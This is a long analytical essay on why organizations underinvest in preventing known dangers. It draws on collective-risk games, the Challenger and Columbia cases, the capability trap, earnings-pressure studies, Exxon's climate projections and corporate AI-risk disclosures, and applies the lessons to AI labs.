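The experiments with mice and the charity tested concern for others. An executive who expects to be caught in an AI disaster has a selfish reason to prevent it. The collective-risk game, which the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, tests whether such a reason is enough. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original rules. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the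 players keep whatever they haven't contributed. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, which they know from the start.

An equal share of the target is €20 per player, or €2 a round, which leaves each player €20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying for the target is therefore well worth it at 90%, breaks even at 50% and loses money at 10%. A group that misses the target at 10% isn't underinvesting, judged by its own interest. Even at 25%, the figure Amodei gave for AI going very badly, players who cared only about their average winnings would be right not to pay, because prevention costs half their money.

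When the risk was 90%, only about half the groups reached €120, although every player knew the risk and would have gained from success. An invented example shows how a group can fall short. Player A gives €4 every round, and B, C and D each give €2. Player E gives nothing for five rounds and then €2 a round, and F gives nothing.

After five rounds the fund holds €50, which is €10 behind schedule. E then starts giving more, which raises contributions to €12 a round. That would have been enough from the start, but the group never makes up the shortfall. After nine rounds it has €98. It needs €22 in the last round, and the most that six players can give is €24.

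| Player | Money left after round 9 | Average winnings if round 10 repeats round 9 | Winnings if the group finds the €22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €4 | €0 | €0 |
| B, C and D | €22 each | €2 each | €18 each |
| E | €32 | €3 | €28 |
| F | €40 | €4 | €38 |

The last column assumes that F gives €2 and everyone else €4. Nobody would be worse off than in a failure, and all but A would be much better off. But the plan brings in exactly €22, so it fails if even one player gives €2 less. Any money the others put in is then wasted, so a player who expects the others to hold back should hold back too. B, C and D also have to pay extra so that F can keep €38.

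The game has one stable outcome in which everyone pays a fair share and another in which nobody pays anything, because no player can fund the target alone. Doubt about the danger plays no part in this failure. The game resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model at intermediate levels of danger, where two firms with the same beliefs can end up either racing or pacing. A lab's leaders could likewise believe their own risk estimate and want the industry to slow down, but keep going because they expect others to.

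Communication can help a group avoid a shared loss. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which, for the first three rounds, software made three poor players contribute the maximum and three rich players contribute nothing. Without communication, the groups tended to keep to that pattern. When players could announce non-binding pledges, the rich ones signaled that they would make up the difference, and groups avoided the loss much more often. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results when players could communicate, although this did not sway committed free riders.

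### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The players in Milinski's game knew that €120 would make them safe, but no lab knows how much mitigation would be enough or which model will be the first that could cause a catastrophe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters with 400 students, in groups of ten, at the University of Magdeburg.

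Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. In another variation, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

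| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when they didn't know how bad the loss would be, but they did much worse when they didn't know where the threshold lay. This is because a known threshold can make every player decisive. If a group has 149 chips and needs 150, the player who pays €1 for the last one saves €15. When the threshold is unknown, an extra chip in the uncertain range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the ordinary payment. The group of ten therefore gains €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the buyer gains only €0.20. A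 lab faces the same externality problem when it pays for mitigation that protects everyone.

The same uncertainty also affected whether students kept their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer. Pledges were non-binding in both cases, but students had a strong selfish reason to keep them only when the threshold was known. By this logic, a lab is most likely to keep a voluntary promise when breaking it would hurt the lab itself.

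Reviewing pledges may not help much. In 2016, Barrett and Dannenberg tested a pledge-and-review process like the one in the Paris climate agreement and found that the review did little to raise contributions. Hurlstone and colleagues showed players everyone's proposals, pledges and running contributions after each round, but groups still gave less when the threshold was uncertain.

Knowing more about the threshold helps, but the knowledge has to be very precise. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, no group avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 135 and 165, and 40% did when it lay between 145 and 155. Their own experiment, with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, tested a warning that arrived halfway through the game. The threshold could at first be anything from $0 to $240. A warning that narrowed it to between $108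 and $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably, while a warning that narrowed it to between $84 and $156 did not. Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to give labs such a warning. These results suggest that a test would change little if it showed only that danger was somewhere ahead.

A group can lose in these games without having underinvested. In the Australian game with an uncertain threshold and no warning, the best total for the group was about $107, which gave it only a 44% chance of avoiding the loss. The groups gave an average of $101, while selfish players would have given $11. In the German game, the best total was 200 chips, and the groups bought fewer than 80. So only the German groups clearly spent less than was best for the group, and even they bought more than selfish players, who in theory would buy none.

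### Benefits that come later, to other people

In all these games, players who prevented the loss collected their money soon afterward. Jacquet and colleagues (2013) changed when the benefit arrived and who received it. According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, each player had €40 and could donate to a climate advertising campaign over ten rounds. A group that donated more than half its money symbolically avoided dangerous climate change and earned another €45 per player.

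Some groups would receive the bonus the next day and others several weeks later. For a third set of groups, the money would go toward planting trees, whose benefits would come over decades and go mostly to other people. All of these groups failed to reach the target. The delay of several weeks had a weaker effect.

This is the most direct experimental support for incentive timing, but it doesn't isolate delay. Only a player with an enormous discount rate would rather keep about €20 today than receive €45 in a few weeks, so distrust of the other players may explain some of the failures with the short delay. The tree planting changed who benefited as well as when, so an externality explains the collapse at least as well as impatience does. Similarly, in the arithmetic for the trillion-dollar firm, the losses that fell on others mattered far more than the five-year wait.

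### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid a conflict between belief and action by not forming the belief. In an experiment by the economists Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), participants could either receive $6 while a stranger received $1, or have both receive $5. When participants could see these payoffs, 74% chose the equal split.

In a second version, a coin flip decided whether the stranger's payoffs were swapped. If they were, the $6 option was also better for the stranger. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but about half did not. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% chose the equal split, and everyone who had not clicked took the $6.

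Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that some people had not bothered to click. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payoffs and one that did not, so that both choices took the same effort. They also kept the choices anonymous, even to the experimenters. Among 54 students, the share choosing the equal split fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% chose the uninformative folder. The sample was small, but Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type and describe willful ignorance as reducing altruistic behavior.

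A lab could do the equivalent by skipping the test most likely to give it a reason for delay. It could then honestly report a low risk estimate, and outsiders comparing that estimate with its spending would see little gap between belief and action. Labs do run and publish tests for dangerous capabilities, which is evidence against the idea that they avoid such tests altogether. But a lab could still test selectively, looking hard where it expects reassuring results.

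How to discourage people from avoiding information depends on why they avoid it. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch et al., 2024) separates three motives that the original experiment did not distinguish: fear of looking selfish to others, a sense that the norm of fairness applies less, and the wish to avoid guilt. If a lab skips tests mainly to protect its image, requiring it to disclose which ones it skipped would remove the advantage of skipping them. This rule would have less effect on executives who want to avoid guilt.

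### From students to companies

Most participants were students, playing for sums that rarely exceeded €50, usually with anonymous strangers. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would leave with a loss. A lab's executives have fortunes and careers at stake on one side of the decision and, if they believe their own estimates, their lives on the other. These games can't show whether larger stakes would make them more careful or more competitive.

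Real leaders also know their rivals, deal with them for years and can build or lose a reputation. That should make cooperation easier than it was for anonymous students in a single session. But the students didn't have to answer to investors or pay thousands of employees out of the money they contributed.

None of the games reproduces a company's chain of command. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes the closest one, a version of the collective-risk game played by 630 students from five German universities. Extortion here means giving less than a fair share and leaving the others to choose between covering the shortfall and losing everything. If shareholders choose executives in the same way, a hierarchy could make a lab bargain harder over who bears the cost of safety.

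Companies also employ people whose job is to deal with the danger, and their colleagues might leave it to them. Darley and Latané tested a similar situation by telling some students that the other listener was a premedical student with emergency-room experience. All five students in that condition reported the seizure rather than leaving it to the apparent expert, but five people are too few to show whether people generally defer to experts.

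Repeat experiments show that the behavior is stable, but they don't remove these limits because they mostly use the same kinds of participants and stakes. Hurlstone and colleagues repeated two conditions from an earlier German experiment, in which groups gave an average of €121 when the threshold was known and €101 when it was uncertain. Their Australian groups gave $119 and $101. Vriens and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated a collective-risk game with one round a day for 28 days, to see whether living through Covid-19 had changed how people played it. FORRT's *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed but notes that contributions and success rates stayed similar. Living through the pandemic apparently did little to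 make people more willing to contribute in the game.

The most important difference may be the absence of law, since nobody in these games could punish a player for breaking a pledge or require a minimum contribution. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If a country would lose more from such restrictions than it gains by free riding, it is better off joining as long as the others join too, even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

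## Studies of other organizations that knew of a danger

People in a company or a government agency, unlike the students in the collective-risk games, have superiors, budgets to defend and past experience of the danger. When one of their choices looks reckless in hindsight, it is often the last of many small ones. Sociologists and economists have traced such choices in organizations whose staff knew about a problem.

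### How a known fault became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber seals called O-rings, a primary and a backup, should have kept the gas in. Engineers and managers at NASA had known for years that the gas sometimes eroded the seals.

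The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how they came to accept this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The book popularized her term for the process, "normalization of deviance", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

When a shuttle came back with a damaged O-ring seal, engineers formally recorded the damage as a possible danger, studied it and concluded that the joint would still hold. Managers officially accepted the risk, and the next shuttle flew. When damage appeared again, the engineers compared it with the damage they had accepted before rather than with the original design, in which the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. The limit on acceptable damage therefore rose a long way, though no one ever decided on a large increase. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how NASA waived its own O-ring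 requirements instead of halting flights to redesign the joint, because the backup ring had held every time.

The warnings also came in a misleading order, according to *System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan that compares Challenger with Columbia, the shuttle lost in 2003. Early on, a flight with damage would come before one with little or none, so it seemed to the engineers that their latest fix had worked. Some incidents were worse than anything they had accepted, but the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Eventually the damage became so common that it seemed to show the machine was behaving as predicted.

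Each safe return was evidence that the shuttle was safe, but weaker evidence than it felt. Challenger's last flight followed 24 successful shuttle flights. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 38% (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The flight record could hardly settle that disagreement, since 24 successes were likely on either estimate.

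NASA stopped flying when a fault plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct. But the schedule and budget didn't allow a thorough study of ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The people who could have insisted on such a study relied on the project teams for information. NASA's formal review before each launch was adversarial and open to everyone, but reviewers kept accepting the teams' conclusions. The internal safety staff got their money and authority from the agency they were checking, and couldn't run their own tests. An outside panel was independent but inspected too rarely.

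After the Challenger accident, the commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at the individual space centers still depended on money from the activities they oversaw. Seventeen years after Challenger, Columbia broke up during reentry because foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years, and engineers had repeatedly judged the shuttle safe to fly despite it.

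On Vaughan's account, Challenger fits the belief-action gap poorly, because by January 1986 NASA was acting on its official belief, which had itself drifted. A frontier lab would have the same problem if its risk estimate stayed low because evaluators compared each new model with the last one, which did no great harm. Anthropic did compare Mythos Preview's risk with that of earlier models, but it later raised one of its risk ratings, which is the opposite of normalization.

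Challenger is also famous because it ended badly, so it is a poor guide to how often tolerated faults lead to disaster. If 1,000 organizations each tolerated a fault they had been warned about, and ten of them suffered a disaster, an inquiry into those ten would find an ignored warning every time, even though 99% of the organizations that ignored one avoided disaster. Vaughan notes that shuttle parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, and nearly all of those anomalies were harmless. Columbia is a second case, but it comes from the same agency and was also chosen because people died. Studying ordinary firms avoids much of this problem.

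### Why prevention loses to urgent work

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines why firms kept abandoning improvement programs that had clear benefits. It draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals, cars and oil.

In their model, a team's output is the time it spends working multiplied by its capability, meaning how much it gets done per hour. Capability wears away unless people spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects. The trouble starts when output falls short of a target:

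1. Managers press people to do more, and people work longer hours.
2. When there are no more hours to add, people take time from maintenance and improvement.
3. Output rises at once, because capability hasn't had time to decline.
4. Capability then falls, output drops below the target again, and managers apply more pressure.

Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. An invented example shows why it is tempting. A team works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and 8 on improvement, and makes 32 units. The 8 hours are just enough to keep its capability steady. When the team puts all 40 hours into production, its capability falls by 3% a month.

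| Month | Weekly output that month | Total since the change, in monthly sums of that figure | Total if the team had kept its 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| 8 | 32 | 288 | 256 |
| 16 | 25 | 514 | 512 |
| 24 | 20 | 691 | 768 |

A manager who moves on within 16 months leaves with a better record than one who protected the improvement time. A successor who takes over in month 16 inherits a team making about 25 units a week instead of 32. Returning to the old split would look like a further failure because it would cut output again at first, to about 16 units a week if the team did it in month 24.

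Managers can also come to overestimate how well pressure works. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a team needs six more productive hours per person each week. Under pressure, workers get two of those hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and they quietly take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees all six, overestimates the value of pressure by a factor of three, and concludes that people had been slacking. Workers have reason to hide the shortcut. At one firm, the engineers called their weekly progress meeting "the liars' club" because everyone overstated how well their part was going.

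The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company. Someone who rescues a late project has a visible achievement, but someone who kept a project on schedule can't easily prove that it would otherwise have run late. Firms in the trap promote the rescuers, who then favor people like themselves. This explanation adds to the account of incentive timing because it doesn't require anyone to be selfish or to discount the future heavily. Talented managers can fall into the trap while trying to do what is best for the firm.

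At a lab, the postponed work might be better monitoring, tighter security or research into why a model misbehaves. The trap is worse there than at a factory, where neglected maintenance eventually reduces output and gives managers a chance to notice. A lab that neglects work to prevent a catastrophe might see no fall in sales or in its models' abilities before the catastrophe happens. Gan's finding that early safety research is the most valuable also suggests the trap is worse for labs, since early work is the easiest to put off.

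The case studies have no control group, and they concern productivity and quality more than safety. Some of the companies did escape, and their leaders often reserved the time freed by productivity gains for further improvement.

### Earnings targets and elections

Executives report choosing short-term results over long-term value. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed financial executives for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005) and received usable answers from 401 firms, a response rate of 10.4%. Seventy-eight percent said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. If the company looked likely to miss an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, which includes research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even at a small loss of value.

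One question isolated the effect of the earnings target. The executives imagined a project that would return 16% a year at a firm whose capital cost 12%, so the project was worth doing. Analysts expected the firm to earn $1.90 a share. Executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average when the project would lower earnings from $2.00 to $1.90 a share, and at 59% when the same project would lower them from $1.90 to $1.80, missing that forecast.

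The target can't be the whole explanation, though. When earnings were going to be $1.40 anyway, far below the forecast, the average chance was lower still, at 52%. Executives seem to have disliked reporting a worse figure even when they were going to miss the target either way.

Many AI developers have been private companies without quarterly forecasts to meet, but this may not protect their long-term work. Only 46 of the survey's responses came from private firms, but 86% of those said they would cut discretionary spending to reach an earnings target. Technology firms were also more willing than others to make such cuts (90% compared with 79%). These answers are about research and maintenance in general, so they don't show that firms cut safety spending.

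Injury records come closer to showing it. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared US firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The data covered 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

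*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that firms that only just met earnings expectations had injury rates about 12% higher than other firms. *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* (OHS Insider) gives the rates as one worker in 24 at those firms and one in 27 at the others, a difference of about five injured workers per thousand.

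Financial trouble is a poor explanation for the extra injuries, because firms that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts to discretionary spending. The data can't prove that the earnings target caused them, since managers who manipulate earnings may be careless in other ways too.

The link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, and where firms depended on government contracts they could lose over a poor safety record. All three conditions make injuries more expensive for the firm. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow. So analysts, whose forecasts create the pressure, may also discourage some of the harm, perhaps because they ask about safety. Managers discussed safety more often on earnings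 calls when more analysts were present.

Politicians face a similar problem with disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending did not detectably increase the party's vote share, although each dollar saved about $15 in later damage. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

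The $15 is an average over projects that went ahead, so the next project might save less. Even so, with a return that high, spending could rise a lot before an extra dollar of preparedness prevented only a dollar of damage.

Voters in the paper seem to have cared more about who benefited from spending than about when the benefits came, although the title suggests simple impatience. They didn't reward preparedness projects, even those that began and ended within one presidential term. The only relief spending they rewarded was direct payments to individuals, not spending on shared needs such as clearing debris. Who benefited probably also mattered more than when in the climate game, where players failed to fund tree planting.

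*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about prevention. In its national surveys, large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even when it meant higher taxes or less relief. Ballot measures on prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. The paper suggests that voters may simply not hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* adds that legislators typically underestimate the public's interest. If that is right, politicians neglect prevention partly because they underestimate what they would gain from it. A lab's leaders could make the same mistake about customers or investors, in which case better publicity for safety work would help.

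### What Exxon's scientists knew

NASA's managers persuaded themselves that the O-rings were safe, and the managers in the capability trap didn't understand what they were losing. Exxon is a harder case because its scientists understood the danger well. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes analyzed all 16 available projections of global temperature that the company's scientists reported in internal memos and scientific papers between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, often with outside researchers.

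Supran and his co-authors counted a projection as accurate if it matched later warming within the margin of error. By that test, 10 of the 16 projections were accurate, or 12 after correcting for differences in the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed. The published range of 63% to 83% comes from counting each graph or table once and varying the test. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C a decade, the same as academic and government projections within the uncertainty. The scientists also correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

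In 2000, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. In 2005 he pointed to sunspots and the Earth's wobble as possible causes. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still stressed uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns to sell shares in them. This involvement is a reason to check their reading of the company's public statements, but it matters less for the projections, which anyone can compare with the temperature record.

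The study shows that Exxon had the knowledge, but the projections and speeches don't show how much it spent on mitigation or whether Raymond privately accepted what the scientists had written. The externality is enough to explain the company's conduct. The warming Exxon correctly forecast, 0.20°C a decade, mostly harms people outside the company, so an oil firm could accept every number and still see no profit in selling less oil.

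Unlike Exxon's executives, several AI executives publicly warn of the danger themselves, so public denial can't be what holds back mitigation at their companies. But Exxon's history gives reason to doubt that good internal science will change what a firm does. A lab's researchers could measure a risk precisely and publish the result without changing the lab's reasons for racing.

### Safety rules that don't reach the danger

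Organizations often respond to a known danger by writing a policy, and the policy can exist for years with little effect. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Schools, hospitals and firms adopt many of their formal structures, such as policies, because the public, regulators and professional bodies expect them to. These structures bring legitimacy and funding, but following them strictly may interfere with daily work. So organizations keep the structures, let staff work as before, and avoid inspecting themselves too closely, a practice called decoupling.

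In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a second form, in which an organization faithfully carries out a policy that does little to achieve its purpose. They expect this to become more common as audits and reporting rules spread, because an auditor can check whether staff followed a procedure much more easily than whether it worked.

Both forms occurred at NASA. In the first, policy didn't govern practice, because the safety office lacked the authority it had been promised. In the second, staff carried out the launch review in full without catching the danger, and Vaughan reports that following all the rules convinced people they had done everything possible. Repenning and Sterman found the first form at a company whose engineers worked around a new design process while appearing to follow it. Another firm hired "compliance managers"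 to enforce its process, which would not help if the process itself didn't work.

If an AI lab skips a test that its safety framework requires, an auditor with access to the records can discover it. But the records will show no violation if the lab runs every test and no result would have delayed the release. To detect that, an outsider would have to ask beforehand which results would stop the launch, then see whether the lab stopped when one appeared.

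A company can decouple its policy from its practice without acting in bad faith. It may sincerely adopt a policy before it knows how to carry it out, and its safety staff can use the public promise to hold the leadership to account. The test is whether, over the following years, the company brings its practice closer to the policy or revises the policy to fit what it already does.

### Organizations that did invest

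Some organizations manage serious danger well for decades. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organizations, which included air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described how a young carrier crew with constant turnover lands jets about a minute apart on a moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they see a danger.

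Reporting a danger can also earn credit when it stops work, unlike at the car company where an engineer said nobody gets credit for prevention. In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld retell an incident on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. A seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony on deck.

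People on carriers learn about mistakes faster than people in the shuttle program did. An officer grades every landing, so a pilot's bad habit shows up within days. Individuals are responsible for specific things, and the crew member who looks after an aircraft has his or her name painted on it. Before a ship deploys, people from outside its chain of command test the crew. The shuttle had flown only 24 times in almost five years before the Challenger accident. Responsibility for its O-rings was spread across a long chain of reviews, and independent inspectors seldom came.

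The Navy learned much of this from accidents. In 1954, the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft. Their rate of major accidents fell from around 50 per 100,000 flight hours in the early 1950s to two or three by the 1990s. Carriers also don't risk losing customers to a competitor while they search the deck for a missing tool.

Studying only successful organizations can be as misleading as studying only famous disasters. Scott Sagan made this objection in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of US nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder and shot at it. Because an alarm was wired wrongly, pilots at a Wisconsin base then ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. A clean record may therefore be partly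 due to luck, and it gives an organization less reason to look for its close calls.

Commercial firms can also be pushed to act, even on harms to other people. In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the British firms with similar European firms before and after the change. The British firms cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

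Other estimates of the same law's effect are larger. A 2020 draft by Downar and colleagues estimated that it cut emissions by 14% to 18% and that production costs rose 9%, which extra sales almost offset. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a cut of about 16%. In another version of their paper, they attribute the cuts to pressure from investors, competitors and others with a stake in the firms. The spread suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on which firms and methods researchers choose, but all the estimates show a reduction.

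The firms did not need to believe more strongly in climate change to make these cuts. The law made their emissions visible and comparable, and it applied to all listed firms at once, so no company had to go first. But an 8% cut is far short of what preventing dangerous warming would take. Reporting can get firms to make cheap cuts they had neglected, even if it doesn't get them to give up a profitable business.

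AI developers share some of these conditions. Users and testers find ordinary failures every day, but developers get no feedback on whether their precautions would prevent a catastrophe. Even 24 harmless releases would be weaker evidence of that than 24 shuttle flights were, since each new model is more capable than the last. Assigning responsibility to a named person is easier than getting that feedback. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the position of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023, though the position helps only if the officer can stop a launch without losing the job.

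Outside inspection of AI labs varies more in strength. If a lab invites an evaluator and chooses what to show them, the evaluator is in much the same position as NASA's reviewers, who relied on the project teams for their analysis. An evaluator who can demand records and run independent tests is closer to the inspectors who board an aircraft carrier. Companies' own disclosures about AI risk are a weaker check than either.

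Mandatory reporting may be the easiest of these conditions to copy, but nobody has a unit for the chance of an AI catastrophe that is comparable across companies, as a tonne of carbon dioxide is. A reporting rule would therefore have to use counts of incidents, or inputs such as compute and staff, which a lab could raise for show.

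## Surveys and disclosures of companies that use AI

Unlike the leaders of frontier labs, most companies that use AI haven't publicly warned of a catastrophe, so they may not believe the risk is high. Their survey answers and public documents help distinguish companies that recognize a danger and neglect it from those that haven't recognized it.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for statements about AI risk. They chose the 100 largest by market value and another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model sorted the relevant passages into 24 kinds of risk, and a human reviewer decided whether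 each company had acknowledged each kind.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. About 65 of the 100 smaller companies sampled acknowledged none, which brings the estimate for the top 1,000 to 62%. Because those 100 smaller companies represent 900, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 70%. The largest companies most often acknowledged the risk of discrimination (41%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud (29%) and loss of privacy (26%).

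*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study in which the same group had asked 272 AI experts how dangerous each of the 24 risks was. The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 in two scenarios, one where companies and governments add no precautions specific to AI and one where they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

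| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions | Largest 100 companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 2% |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 17% | 7% | 0% |

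Catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similar damage to something such as democracy. Since $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, these figures aren't comparable with Amodei's 25%. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same period.

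The drop between the two scenarios is some evidence against the argument that extra mitigation would achieve little. The experts expected practical efforts to remove nearly half of the risk from dangerous capabilities and more than half of the risk from racing. But the researchers didn't specify those efforts, and by calling them cost-effective, they may have led the experts to assume that the efforts would work.

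Companies' acknowledgement of risks had no clear relation to how severe experts considered them. The rank correlation was −0.16, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). With only 23 risks to compare, the uncertainty is wide (−0.54 to 0.28), so a weak relation in either direction is possible, but the data rule out a strong tendency for companies to talk most about the most severe risks.

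The companies did talk more about risks to themselves. Experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a five-point scale, and a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each additional point. Whether experts thought a company was responsible for dealing with the risk made no apparent difference. Some acknowledgements that seem to concern other people are also about the company. For example, the researchers counted a passage from Disney under the devaluation of human creativity, but Disney was discussing whether the law would protect its own intellectual property.

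Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI models. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination, and two (15%), IBM and Google's parent company Alphabet, acknowledged the risk of misalignment. Alphabet had noted in its 2024 safety framework that guarding against AI systems that act against humans might require additional components.

The 15% figure probably understates what developers say about misalignment, because it excludes the reports they publish on individual models and most interviews and speeches. It also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly listed and Anthropic's share prospectus came out too late to be included.

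Only one company in the sample acknowledged that competition could make AI less safe. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, warned that some other vendors might be "tempted to cut corners or skip steps in the name of staying competitive".

### Why an acknowledgement proves so little

Companies may publicly acknowledge AI risk, or stay silent about it, for reasons unrelated to what they believe. A lawyer may add a sentence about a risk that no executive has thought about. Another company may work hard on a risk but keep quiet to avoid alarming customers. Saeri and colleagues point out that outsiders can't distinguish a silent company that manages its risks well from one that ignores them. They emailed companies to invite corrections, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email replied.

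Companies' actions are even harder to identify from their disclosures. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies reported at least one mitigation, while 68 acknowledged at least one risk, so at least three described a precaution without naming any of the 24 risks. The researchers had planned to match each mitigation to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail. A company that says it has an ethics committee and keeps humans involved in decisions might be guarding against biased hiring, leaked data or no specific risk. The researchers' coders also often disagreed about what kind of mitigation a passage described, partly because their list of categories was still a draft.

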